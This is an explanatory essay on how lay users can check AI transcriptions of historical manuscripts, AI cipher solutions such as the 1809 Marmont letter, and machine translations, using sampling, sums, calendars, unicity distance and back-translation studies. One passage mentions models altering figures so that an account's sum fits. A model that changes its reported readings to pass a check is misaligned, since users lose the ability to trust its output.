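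The reader should ideally type each line from the image before seeing the AI's version, because someone who has already read *Kind* may see a K in an unclear letter. *Is That Transcription Really Human?* (2025), by the transcription platform company FromThePage, warns that plausible AI text can mislead even experienced readers, and that spot-checking it takes special techniques to reduce bias.

Human readers make mistakes too. According to Generative History, expert transcription services guarantee a 1 percent character error rate on legible text. If those errors were randomly spread, about a third of 40-character lines would contain at least one. The woman and her reader should therefore agree beforehand on what counts as a wrong line, such as one with a changed name, number or meaning. In Levchenko's check, two people with the same guidelines differed on about 7 of 500 lines, so unless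 someone settles such differences, even a very large sample can't show much about error rates below about 1.4 percent.

### Why important passages need their own check

Suppose one line of the diary names the father of an illegitimate child. A sample of 300 lines out of 4,800 has a one in 16 chance of including it. If the sample misses that line and all 300 lines are correct, the woman knows that the diary as a whole is well transcribed, but she has no direct evidence about that name. The model is also more likely to misread names than ordinary words, because context helps it less with them. It could get 99 percent of lines right and make most of its mistakes in the names.

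She should therefore list the names, dates, places and amounts that she plans to use, and have the reader check every one. That list can't replace the random sample, because Tanner's objection still applies. Correct names don't show that the rest of the text is right. If she can pay to have 60 lines checked, she might choose 30 from the passages that matter and 30 at random.

Sampling makes little sense for a short document. If the AI has misread one line of a 24-line letter, a reader who checks 12 random lines will miss the error half the time. It would be better to have the reader check the whole letter.

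### How archives and volunteers check AI transcriptions

People can't check every line of a large collection. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of images that FamilySearch had made searchable with AI transcriptions grew from 100 million to 1.2 billion, according to *What's New from FamilySearch at RootsTech 2026* (2026). At one minute per image, checking them all would take 20 million hours. *National Archives Goes AI* (2024) reports that FamilySearch also transcribed 2.3 million pages of Revolutionary War pension files for the US National Archives. FamilySearch trained its model on the 30,000 pages, about 1.3 percent, that volunteers had transcribed.

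FamilySearch's volunteers check dates, places and family members as well as names, according to FamilySearch's *AI Developments in Genealogy* and The Family History Guide's *New at FamilySearch*. FamilySearch still advises people to look at the original image whenever they can.

The volunteers can also be wrong. In *Quick Name Review*, a post on FamilySearch's forum, barbaragailsmith1 (2025) complains that other reviewers approve wrong names and even words that aren't names. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reason to treat a reviewed name as more reliable than an unreviewed one, but not certain.

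Other projects require several people to agree. In a Library of Congress project on old radio and television programmes, volunteers correct AI transcripts, and others approve each change or suggest another. Nextgov's *How the Library of Congress is using both AI and volunteers* (2026) reports that a transcript counts as complete only when the volunteers reach consensus.

Scholarly editors check more than a sample. For the letters of Taylor and Fillmore, at least two people examine each manuscript, going over it at least four times between them. *Gemini as Transcriber?* limits any use of AI to the first draft and keeps every later round of proofreading. The editor expects this approach to improve quality without saving much time.

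The University of Virginia test was quicker and less formal. On 21 January 2026, dozens of staff split into groups of four and chose from 15 documents spanning 600 years, including ledgers, maps and Arabic texts. They gave each document to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot and scored the answers for transcription, translation, formatting and context. Nearly every group rated Gemini highest, and all gave Copilot low marks. One of the librarians said that every name Copilot transcribed from police records of the 1830s and 1840s was wrong.

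Minturn gives no error counts, and the scores mixed transcription with historical explanation, so they don't show how much better Gemini was at reading. But the staff tested the tools on the kind of material they work with, and some of the staff could judge the results. One librarian pointed out that Copilot, which they had rated worst, was the chatbot the university already gave everyone for free.

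## Using sums, dates, other records and cipher keys as tests

Some parts of a document have to agree with each other. The entries in an account should add up to the total, and the weekday given with a date should match that date. A user can check this in her own document without a page whose correct reading is already known or help from someone who reads the script.

### Sums

Suppose the account book with the payment to Anna Maurer has four entries and a total, in florins, and the AI misreads one digit.

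| | On the page | AI reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Maurer | 150 | 750 |
| The smith | 38 | 38 |
| Seed | 47 | 47 |
| Roof repairs | 66 | 66 |
| Total in the book | 301 | 301 |
| What the entries add up to | 301 | 901 |

The AI's entries come to 600 florins more than the total in the book. If only one digit is wrong, it must be a hundreds digit that is off by six. Either the 7 in the entry of 750 is really a 1, or the 3 in the total of 301 is really a 9. The user only needs to compare those two digits with others on the page. If the difference is a multiple of nine, the AI may have swapped two neighbouring digits. Reading 47 as 74, for example, makes the sum 27 too high.

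Amounts in old currencies often need converting before a user can check the sums. In southern Germany, 60 kreuzer made a florin until the 1870s. An entry of 64 kreuzer would be suspicious in itself, because a clerk would normally have written 1 florin 4 kreuzer.

The figures may not add up to the written total even when the AI has read them all correctly, because clerks made mistakes. They can also add up by accident if two errors cancel out, and a matching total doesn't show that the AI read the names beside the amounts correctly.

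A model may also change a figure to make the sum fit, as models did with Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's false equations. To prevent this, the user can photograph the entries and the total separately, upload them in separate chats and do the addition herself. The model then can't adjust the entries to a total it hasn't seen, so a match is much better evidence that it read the figures correctly.

### Weekdays and dates

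14 July 1789 was a Tuesday, so a reading of "Tuesday 17 July 1789" fails a weekday check because the 17th was a Friday. A wrong day passes only if it is off by a multiple of seven. July 1789 had three other Tuesdays, so a wrong day chosen at random from that month would pass 3 times in 30.

The weekday test catches most single wrong digits in the day of the month. A wrong tens digit moves the date by 10, 20 or 30 days, which always changes the weekday because none of these is a multiple of seven. A wrong last digit passes only if it is off by seven, as when 11 becomes 18. The test also catches many wrong months and years, but not all. April and July always begin on the same weekday, and 14 July was also a Tuesday in 1778 and 1795.

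Online calendars give the weekday for any date, but the user has to choose the right calendar. Russia kept the older Julian calendar until 1918, and in 1789 that calendar was 11 days behind the Gregorian calendar used in France. Tuesday 14 July in France was therefore Tuesday 3 July in Russia. The Gregorian calendar gives Friday for 3 July 1789, so a correct reading of a Russian letter dated Tuesday 3 July would seem wrong.

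The man with the Ottoman deed has a similar problem. If the year on the deed is 1308, it could be the Islamic lunar year that began in August 1890 or the Ottoman financial year that began in March 1892. He needs to know which calendar the deed uses before he compares the date with the family's history.

Writers also get dates wrong, so a mismatch is a reason to look at the digits again, not proof of a misreading. A match can mislead when the date is famous. "14 July 1789", the day the Bastille was stormed, appears far more often in a model's training data than "21 July 1789". If the model misread the second date as the first, the weekday would still fit, because both days were Tuesdays.

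### Comparison with other records

The woman with the Kurrent letter can't tell from the German whether the family lost a cow (*Rind*) or a child (*Kind*) in March. If one of the family's children died that month, the parish burial register should normally have an entry. If it has none, *Rind* becomes more likely, though the family may have buried the child in another parish.

Many registers give a person's age at death in years, months and days. A user can subtract the age from the date of death and compare the result with the date of baptism. A wrong digit in any of the three will usually leave a gap of months or years. A gap of a few days means little, because families did not always baptise a child on the day of its birth.

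A match is weak evidence if the model could have taken the detail from the same record or from what she told it about her family. As with known pages, she should get the transcription first, with web search off, and then look for records. The best evidence is a match on a detail she didn't expect, such as a godfather's name that she then finds in a register nobody has put online.

### One key for a whole message

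A person who knows nothing about old handwriting can check a solution to a cipher more thoroughly than a reading of any ordinary letter. A cipher hides a message by a fixed rule, called the key, and anyone who has the key can apply it mechanically. If the message is long enough and one key turns all of it into sense, the solution is almost certainly right.

Two ciphers by the 17th-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart show how this works. The shorter one consists of two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that the model found the key in 44 minutes. The cipher comes just after 32 numbered petitions in Urquhart's book. The first number in each line refers to a word in the first petition, the second to a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of those words spell the message.

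The first line begins 5, 3, 27, so a user can open the book and check that the fifth word of the first petition begins with O, the third word of the second with G and the 27th word of the third with O. The full line is "O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND", and the next one rhymes with it. The only exception is a two-word Latin phrase that has to be counted as a single word.

The model solved the longer cipher, of 285 numbers, with a similar rule that uses pages instead of petitions. Nine letters in the middle came out as CONERTHTO, which makes no sense, and after that point the page numbers are off by one. These faults are weaker evidence against the solution than they might seem, because a solver who was adjusting the rule to get English would have adjusted it there too.

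A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog (2026) checked that passage against scans of a copy printed in 1652 and got the same nine letters. In November, David Oranchak, who led the team that solved one of the Zodiac killer's ciphers, wrote on the blog that both solutions appear to be correct.

People who write in cipher make mistakes. The National Archives' *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* describes a 1670 letter whose writer left out a couple of letters by accident and filled the ends of lines with meaningless ones. A good solution can have such exceptions, but they should be rare and the solver should list them.

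Láng points out in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* (2025) that anyone can test a simple cipher's key on a different part of the text. A user who asks a chatbot to solve a cipher can hold back the last few lines, so that the chatbot can't adjust its key to fit them, and then apply the key to those lines herself.

### How long a message must be

In the 1940s, the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long a message must be before only one key is likely to make sense of it. This length is the unicity distance. The simplest case is a substitution cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet always becomes the same other letter. The key has 26 choices for A, 25 for B and so on:

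26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ ≈ 2^88.4 possible keys

Choosing one key therefore takes 88.4 bits of information. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The remaining 3.2 bits are redundancy, and this is what exposes a wrong key. Each extra letter leaves only one in 2^3.2, or about one in nine, of the wrong keys that still give English. After n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that give English is

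2^88.4 / 2^(3.2n) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

This falls to one when n = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

| Length of message | Wrong keys expected to give English |
|---|---|
| 20 letters | 22 million |
| 28 letters | 0.4 |
| 40 letters | 0.000000000001 |

Many of the 22 million keys give the same text, because a short message doesn't use every letter of the alphabet. The redundancy figure is an average for ordinary English, so a message full of names or odd spellings needs more letters. But the table shows why a solution to a 100-letter inscription can be close to certain, when one based on only 20 letters proves very little.

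Ciphers with more signs need longer messages. Many old ciphers hid which letters were common by giving each of them several signs. If a cipher has 100 signs and each could stand for any of 26 letters, the key takes about 470 bits, so the message needs about 150 letters. Láng describes a proposed solution to the first half of the Zodiac killer's 340-character cipher, with nearly 100 signs for about 170 characters. That is barely enough text even with perfect spelling, and specialists did not accept the solution. Oranchak's team later solved the whole message. Others repeated the work with similar results, and the FBI confirmed the team's solution.

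### Codebooks

In a codebook, each number stands for a whole word. Suppose a book has 500 numbers, and each could mean any of 2,000 words. Specifying one word takes about 11 bits, so specifying the whole key takes about 5,500 bits. If a word in a normal sentence carries about 7 bits, each word of the message provides only 4 bits of redundancy to test the key, so testing the whole key takes a message of roughly 1,400 words. A solver with less text has to rely on context or find the codebook.

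One solution to an encrypted 1808 letter from the American diplomat John Armstrong to James Madison falls short of this. AFIO's *We Have a Winner in the Armstrong-Madison Encrypted Letter Contest* (2025), from an association of former US intelligence officers, presents a decoded message about American shipping. The message has 60 words and the table of meanings has 56 code numbers, so the solver had almost one free choice for every word. The table also has no number for several words in the message, including "seamen", "examined" and "receive".

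AFIO cites good grammar, period style and similarity to Armstrong's other letters as evidence for its solution, but an invented letter in Armstrong's style would pass all three tests. Five months later, Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025) described the letter as still unsolved, without mentioning AFIO's solution. Cryptiana is a website on historical ciphers run by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer.

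### Solutions that would fit anything

A solution is seriously weakened if a sign can change its meaning from place to place, though several signs can share one meaning without much harm. Suppose the solver can choose among ten letters each time a sign appears. Each extra sign then multiplies the possible readings by ten, while the redundancy of English rules out all but about one in nine of these. The number of sensible readings therefore grows with the length of the message, so no amount of text can show that one of them is right.

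The Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in an unknown script, has attracted many solutions of this kind. In 1921 the philosopher William Newbold announced that Roger Bacon, a 13th-century friar, had written it to record discoveries made with a telescope and a microscope. Newbold treated tiny marks in the characters as shorthand, turned them into letters and rearranged the letters until they made Latin. Ten years later, the literary scholar John Manly answered that the marks were cracks in the ink. Manly also objected that the rearranging could produce many different messages. Even 20 different letters have more than two billion billion possible orders. Radiocarbon dating has since put the parchment in the early 15th century, more than a hundred years after Bacon's death.

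Other solutions use only the parts of a text that fit. The journalist Michael Drosnin found supposed predictions in the Hebrew Bible by picking out letters at equal intervals and ignoring the rest. As Láng recounts, Drosnin challenged critics to find assassinations predicted in *Moby Dick*, and the mathematician Brendan McKay and colleagues soon found several, including Lincoln's and Kennedy's.

Some true solutions are hard to confirm because the writing itself is irregular. Gábor Tokai and Levente Király read the Rohonc Codex, a religious manuscript in invented signs, as a code for whole words. In their reading, a few signs have several meanings, including one that can mean "we", "man" or "you". But their dictionary, built from some parts of the book, also makes sense of other parts, and it gives the same numbers as the Gospels, such as five loaves and two fish. Láng finds the solution convincing,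 but a reader has to learn much of the proposed language before judging it, which few lay users could do.

### The letter to Marmont

In September 2026, Carter Church, an AI engineer with no experience of historical ciphers, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. The letter came from the headquarters of Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy. The Chinese article *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the work in detail.

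The only complete image of the message was a poor scan from a 1969 journal. It showed one line of plain French and 24 lines of numbers, letters and drawn symbols. The model cut the scan into lines and transcribed the signs. It counted 175 different signs, then merged variants of the same sign and arrived at 155, in a message about 1,300 signs long. A researcher, Daniel Tant, had already worked out 33 of the 155, which covered a third of the message. The model started from these and wrote a program that tried values for the other signs and compared the results with 19th-century French. It found that 29 signs stood for whole words, such as *général*. The model ran for about six hours.

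One reason to accept the solution is that the model tried each meaning it proposed for a sign everywhere else the sign appeared. Another is that the letter is long enough to determine the key. If each of 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, the key would take about 730 bits, and determining it would require about 230 signs of text. The word signs might raise this to around 300, which is still less than a quarter of the letter.

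The decoded text also matches an outside record. On 16 March 1809, Napoleon ordered Eugène to tell Marmont, in cipher, where the French and allied armies were. The decoded letter lists almost the same troops as Napoleon's order, in the same sequence, including about 40,000 Bavarians around Munich and Passau.

The model could have learned about those armies from published books in its training data. The program had also compared its results with other texts, including Marmont's memoirs, which could have biased the solution towards the expected story. Church therefore reran the program without the memoirs or other texts from Napoleon's time, and it recovered the same main content. The model's training could still have influenced the result, but a fixed key limits how much it could distort it. If the model forced a familiar phrase into one line, the signs would have to keep the same meanings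 in the other lines, where they would probably produce nonsense.

The 1865 edition of Napoleon's letters leaves out some words where he tells Marmont not to be frightened by a small group, so it doesn't say what the group was. There, the decoded letter has *quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles*, "a few troops or a gathering of rabble". The model can't have copied this phrase from the edition. But Eugène's staff reworded the order, so the phrase may not be Napoleon's own.

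Church published the transcription, the key and the program so that others could repeat the decoding. Tomokiyo checked the solution and marked the letter as solved on Cryptiana. In Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, Church says there is essentially no chance that a wrong key would give coherent text that fits the history. This claim is fair for the key as a whole but weaker for a sign that appears only once or twice, since a different word might fit there just as well.

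### Other ciphers solved in 2026

According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), Tomokiyo said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on Cryptiana's list since mid-September. The quality of the evidence varies.

In one strong case, GPT-6 Astra also solved an 82-letter German army message from 1941, enciphered on an Enigma machine. Frode Weierud, a specialist in such messages, confirmed the key and the decoded text. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) quotes Weierud as unsure where the model found some of the archive files it cited. That uncertainty doesn't weaken the solution, because anyone can set an Enigma simulator to the key and see whether the message decodes into German.

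The decoding of a German radio message from 1918 is more doubtful. Tech Times' *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reports that the model decoded the message with a historical keyword and matched the contents to naval records. But 凤凰网 notes that the dates of the key and the message do not fully match, and that nobody has independently repeated the decoding. The model compared the time and place in its text with the log of a British warship, HMS *Canterbury*. A model that can search many logs could find one that fits a wrong text. Reapplying the published key to the intercepted message would be a better test than the log.

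## Checking a translation when you know only one of the languages

The woman with the Kurrent letter has an American cousin who knows no German. If she sends him a correct transcription, he can read an AI translation of it but can't check the English against the German. When he writes back, he knows what he wrote in English but can't read the chatbot's German translation.

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) calls these two situations inbound and outbound translation. When the cousin reads her letter, the translation is inbound, and he understands only the translated text. When he sends his reply, the translation is outbound, and he understands only the original.

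Unlike a reader, a sender knows what the translation ought to say and can reword the original if it causes trouble. People with old letters and foreign certificates are mostly readers, but most experiments on translation aids have tested senders.

### Translating the translation back

A sender can check a translation by back-translation, which means having software translate it back into his own language and comparing the result with what he wrote. Suppose the cousin writes "Uncle Fritz kicked the bucket in March", meaning that Fritz died. The table shows four possible German translations, each with a possible back-translation.

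| German version | What a German understands | Back-translation | What the cousin concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Onkel Fritz ist im März gestorben* | He died | Uncle Fritz died in March | Correctly, that it is right |
| *Onkel Fritz ist im März gestürzt* | He had a fall | Uncle Fritz had a fall in March | Correctly, that it is wrong |
| *Onkel Fritz hat im März den Löffel abgegeben* | He died (slang) | Uncle Fritz handed in the spoon in March | Wrongly, that it is wrong |
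| *Onkel Fritz trat im März gegen den Eimer* | He kicked a pail | Uncle Fritz kicked the bucket in March | Wrongly, that it is right |

The spoon version is a good translation, because Germans say that a dead person has handed in the spoon. The error arose in translating it back, so the cousin gets a false alarm. The pail version is a bad translation, but translating it back just as literally restores his own words and hides the mistake.

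Back-translation can hide errors, and it can also make correct sentences look wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 100 translated sentences are wrong, and that back-translation hides 2 of those errors and spoils 9 of the 90 correct sentences. The user then sees 17 suspicious sentences, of which 8 are really wrong. Of the 83 that look fine, 2 are wrong, or about 2.4 percent. In this example, a clean back-translation is good evidence that a sentence was translated correctly, while a suspicious one indicates a real error only about half the time. If back-translation hid most errors, a clean result would be much weaker evidence.

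The cousin should ask for the back-translation in a new chat, where the chatbot can't see his English. He can also avoid the problem with Fritz by writing "died". Back-translation won't tell him much about style, since software can turn clumsy German into smooth English. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a test for AI models in several languages, has the same limitation. Its translation checkers were not native speakers and read back-translations instead, and the paper warns that unnatural wording may remain that a native speaker would have noticed.

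Zouhar and colleagues tested whether back-translation helps senders. They had 52 English speakers fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, such as one for special requests to a hotel. The participants typed in English, saw the translation and could reword their English as often as they liked. On some forms they also saw a back-translation, suggested paraphrases or highlighting on doubtful words. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations from 1 to 5.

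Back-translation raised people's confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but it did not significantly improve the translations. Most of the translations were good, with an average rating of 4.19, so much of the extra confidence may have been justified. But people's confidence correlated only weakly (0.14) with the quality of a particular translation.

Rewording sometimes helped. One participant's "I teach my son English" came out with the Czech word for an Englishman, and adding the word "language" fixed it. Another changed "has expired" to "is out of date", which made the Czech worse. When people who had only the back-translation revised a sentence, the translation matched their English better by 0.33 points, but their English moved away from the message on the form by 0.24 points, which cancelled most of the gain. The translation software was older than today's chatbots, but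 senders can still drift from what they meant in this way.

### Automatic quality scores

Quality estimation software uses the original and the translation to predict how good the translation is, without needing a correct version for comparison. It can score each sentence or mark the words that seem wrong. Because the software compares the texts, it can help a reader who knows only the language of the translation or a sender who knows only the language of the original.

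*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared back-translation with quality labels. In the study, 65 doctors who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation, and 30 saw a label saying that the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. Doctors who knew both languages had already judged which translations were adequate.

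The researchers scored each decision by the doctor's confidence, adding points for a right decision and subtracting them for a wrong one. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations, not a significant change. The results for dangerous sentences were very different.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality label |
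|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines after an epileptic seizure | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Draining of a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels were often wrong about dangerous translations. Of the nine with at least a moderate risk, the software labeled two as keeping all of the meaning and five as keeping most of it. A doctor who saw the back-translation could notice the problem herself. But doctors with labels did better on adequate translations, perhaps because back-translations sometimes make a good translation look bad.

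Which aid is better therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be. For a dose of medicine, catching more errors is worth the extra false alarms. Faulty translations were also unusually common in this test because the researchers chose sentences that were likely to be translated badly. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found a risk of significant harm in 8 percent of Google's Chinese sentences and 2 percent of its Spanish ones. When so few translations are dangerous, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

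Afterwards, the doctors rated how confident they would be using each aid at work. The quality labels averaged 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6, even though back-translation was better at catching dangerous errors.

### Four aids compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested a wider range of aids on 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The participants imagined that they wanted to pass official COVID-19 information to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations, half of which were safe to share and half of which needed a bilingual person to review them. They judged each translation first without help and then with one of four aids:

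- highlights on Spanish words that quality estimation software considered wrong
- a short explanation of the translation's quality, written by an AI model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions, with answers drawn from the original and from the back-translation

Each aid went to 18 people. The last two columns of the table give decisions made with the aid.

| Aid | Right decisions, before | Right decisions, after | Good translations accepted | Faulty translations caught |
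|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| AI explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Everything except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The group using the question table had the best final result, but it had also started with the highest score. Back-translation raised accuracy by 11.3 points and the question table by 10.6, so the experiment doesn't show that the questions were more useful than the back-translation they came from.

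The highlights were on Spanish words, which the participants couldn't read. One complained that there was no point in being told a word was wrong without being told what it meant. The AI explanations were easier to follow, and people found them as helpful as back-translations. But explanations led people to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.2 percent for back-translations. Unlike the highlighted paths in the maze experiments, the explanations gave people little they could check for themselves.

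Even with the question table, people accepted nearly a third of the faulty translations as safe. The task may also have favored back-translation. The researchers had used an AI model to plant errors in correct Spanish translations, for example by leaving out a phrase or changing its meaning. Errors like these usually still show up when the Spanish is translated back into English, so a sender can see them. An idiom translated literally, like the one about the bucket, is more likely to return to the original English wording, which hides the error.

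### Asking the same questions of both versions

The question table comes from a method called AskQE, which Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, designed for senders. It works in five steps:

1. An AI model lists the separate facts in the original sentence, and a second program removes any that contradict the sentence.
2. A model turns the sentence and its facts into questions, usually three or four.
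3. The model answers the questions from the original.
4. Software translates the translation back, and the model answers the same questions from that text.
5. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results.

The score is

AskQE = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N) / N

where N is the number of questions and D is the similarity of the two answers to each, from 0 to 1. Suppose the cousin writes "My grandmother left Hamburg in 1912 with two of her children", and the German version leaves out "two of". The method might produce this:

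| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the grandmother leave? | 1912 | 1912 | 1 |
| Which city did she leave? | Hamburg | Hamburg | 1 |
| How many of her children went with her? | Two | Not stated | 0 |

The score is 2/3, or about 0.67, but the third row is more useful to him because it shows that his German relatives won't learn that some of the children may have stayed behind. If he had only skimmed the back-translation of a long paragraph, he might have missed the two lost words.

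The method can't find an error that the back-translation hides, because it takes its second set of answers from that text. Ki and colleagues argue that good translation software is unlikely to hide errors and will more often add new ones, which would make a user too cautious, but the pail example shows that such software can hide some. The method also had difficulty with changes of emphasis, such as "small" becoming "very small", and with added details that the context already implied.

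AskQE distinguished minor errors from serious ones much better when the errors were planted than when they occurred naturally. For planted errors, the average similarity of the answers was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for changed meanings. For real mistakes in medical translations, it was 0.736 for the mildest and 0.688 for critical ones, a gap small enough that a user could easily overlook it.

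The researchers also simulated decisions about whether to accept these medical translations, without testing people. AskQE's best version agreed with professional judgements 75.75 percent of the time, compared with 68.85 percent for the best rival. A cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five pairs of answers differed, agreed 74.19 percent of the time. Passages averaged only about 3.4 questions, so this rule must have accepted most translations. AskQE's advantage over accepting nearly everything was therefore small.

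When the rule instead allowed only one mismatch, agreement fell to 42.16 percent. Many mismatches are different wordings of the same answer, so the cousin should treat a mismatch as a reason to reread the sentence, not as proof that the translation is wrong.

### What changes for a reader

Back-translation is much less useful for the cousin when he is reading the woman's letter. He has the English, so translating it back gives him German, the language he can't read. He can compare the two German texts letter by letter, but he can't tell which differences matter. The sentence about the cow shows how badly this can go:

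| Translation he received | Back-translation into German | Difference from *Wir haben das Rind im März verloren* |
|---|---|---|
| We lost the child in March (wrong) | *Wir haben das Kind im März verloren* | One letter |
| In March our cow died (right, but free) | *Im März ist unsere Kuh gestorben* | Nearly every word |

If he went by similarity, he would choose the wrong translation. The comparison can still help him if he looks up *Rind* and *Kind* in a dictionary, and he can check that names, years and amounts come back unchanged. But if the transcription already has *Kind*, the match will be perfect and he won't notice the mistake.

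Ki and colleagues tested only senders in the sharing experiment, and they say back-translation would not suit readers. The other aids change too, as the table shows.

| Aid | What a sender gets | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | A text to compare with his own words | A text he can't read |
| Marks on the translation | Marks on words he can't read | Marks on words he can read |
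| Questions | Two sets of answers in his own language | One set of answers he can check, and one he must trust a model to find in the original |
| Second translation | Another text he can't read | Another text he can read |

Readers often have only the translation to go on. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026), a paper on the translation feature of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, warns that such users may accept the feature's output by default. It adds that users who see the feature decode strings of symbols correctly may conclude that it handles ordinary language equally well.

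### A second translation or a literal one

Readers can ask a different system for another translation. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) tested this with 26 US intelligence analysts who knew little or no Persian. Such analysts use machine translation to find relevant foreign texts, which people who know the language then translate.

The analysts read 61 comments from Iranian news sites. They had to decide whether each comment gave a relevant opinion, which country or group it was about, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. Twelve analysts saw one modern translation and 14 saw two, from systems trained differently. For half the tasks, they also saw a literal translation from Motrans, an older program that works from dictionaries. Every word in its output comes from particular words in the original. If a Persian word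 has two meanings, Motrans prints both, as in "who/when".

The extra versions helped analysts decide which comments were relevant. Martindale and Carpuat report the results as odds. The table gives them as percentages for an analyst who would be right three times out of four with one translation.

| What the analyst sees | Odds of a right decision | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 3 to 1 | 75% |
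| One translation and the literal version | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Two translations | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| Two translations and the literal version | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |

The literal version also helped analysts identify whom a comment was about, and several used it to look for keywords. A second modern translation had no clear effect on that task. Neither addition clearly helped them tell praise from criticism, which requires a deeper understanding of the text. Martindale and Carpuat therefore advise against relying on these aids for anything beyond sorting.

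The results may overstate how much an extra translation helps, because the researchers chose conversations with comments that the first system had translated badly and another system had translated better. If two chatbots make the same mistake, as models often do, a second translation will make the mistaken reading look more reliable. In the study, the second translation raised the analysts' confidence, but confident analysts were still more likely to be right, so it didn't seem to make them overconfident.

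A reader who knows only one of the languages can ask two chatbots for separate translations and compare what each sentence says happened, ignoring differences in style. If one has "cow" and the other has "child", the reader knows which word to ask about. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), on ancient Greek medical texts, likewise advises non-experts not to use a single AI translation as evidence.

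He can also ask for a gloss, which gives the meaning of each word in its original order:

| *Wir* | *haben* | *das* | *Rind* | *im* | *März* | *verloren* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | have | the | cow, head of cattle | in the | March | lost |

The word-for-word gloss reads badly, but it shows that a translation with "child" must be wrong if the transcription is right. It also shows when a translation has skipped a word. The cousin should ask for the gloss in a new chat that doesn't include the translation. Looking up the important words in a dictionary is slower, but it gives him evidence that doesn't come from an AI model.

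A word-for-word gloss misleads when the text contains an idiom. For example, a gloss of *Onkel Fritz hat den Löffel abgegeben* would be "Uncle Fritz has handed in the spoon", while a good translation would be "Uncle Fritz has died". When the two disagree like this, the reader should look up the whole phrase before rejecting the translation.

People can get surprisingly far with word meanings and common sense. In *The Chinese Room* (Albrecht, Hwa and Marai, 2009), users who were not bilingual worked with a program designed to help them decode and correct faulty machine translations. They overcame many difficult errors and made sense of passages that had baffled them. *Translating a Language You Don't Know In the Chinese Room* (Hermjakob, May and colleagues) reports that people who didn't know Uyghur could produce fluent English that was nearly adequate in meaning when given the resources a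 translation program uses for that language. Such work takes far more effort than reading a chatbot's answer, but it may be worth it for a crucial sentence, such as one that decides an inheritance.

### Readers with marked errors or the original text

In the newest experiment with readers, Han, Balepur and colleagues gave 45 people English translations of short French recordings to see whether people learn where a translation system tends to fail (*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026).

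Each participant worked through 16 passages, 11 of which had errors that would lead to a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For each sentence, the participant could accept the machine's version or request a professional one. A separate AI model then answered the question from the resulting passage, so the participants couldn't gain points by using what they already knew. If a participant replaced r of the n sentences and the model answered correctly, the score was

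12 × (1 − r/n)

A participant who left a damaging error in place lost 6 points. Suppose one sentence in a four-sentence passage looks suspicious and has a probability p of containing such an error. Leaving it alone earns an average of 12(1 − p) − 6p, or 12 − 18p, points. Replacing it with a professional translation earns 9, so replacing it is better when p is more than one in six. A family can reason the same way about paying someone to translate one line of a letter, though the stakes will be different.

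One group had no aid, another saw a machine transcript of the French, and a third saw highlights on errors in the English. The table gives average total scores by how well people knew French.

| Aid | Basic French | Intermediate French | Fluent French | Questions answered correctly, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 64.6% |
| French transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 68.0% |
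| Error highlights | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 70.0% |

The transcript seems to have helped people with intermediate French, who could use it to see where the system had misheard a word. People with basic French scored slightly lower with it than without any aid. Each of these figures comes from only four to seven people, so the differences between them are unreliable. But it makes sense that showing the original beside the translation helps only people who can read some of the original.

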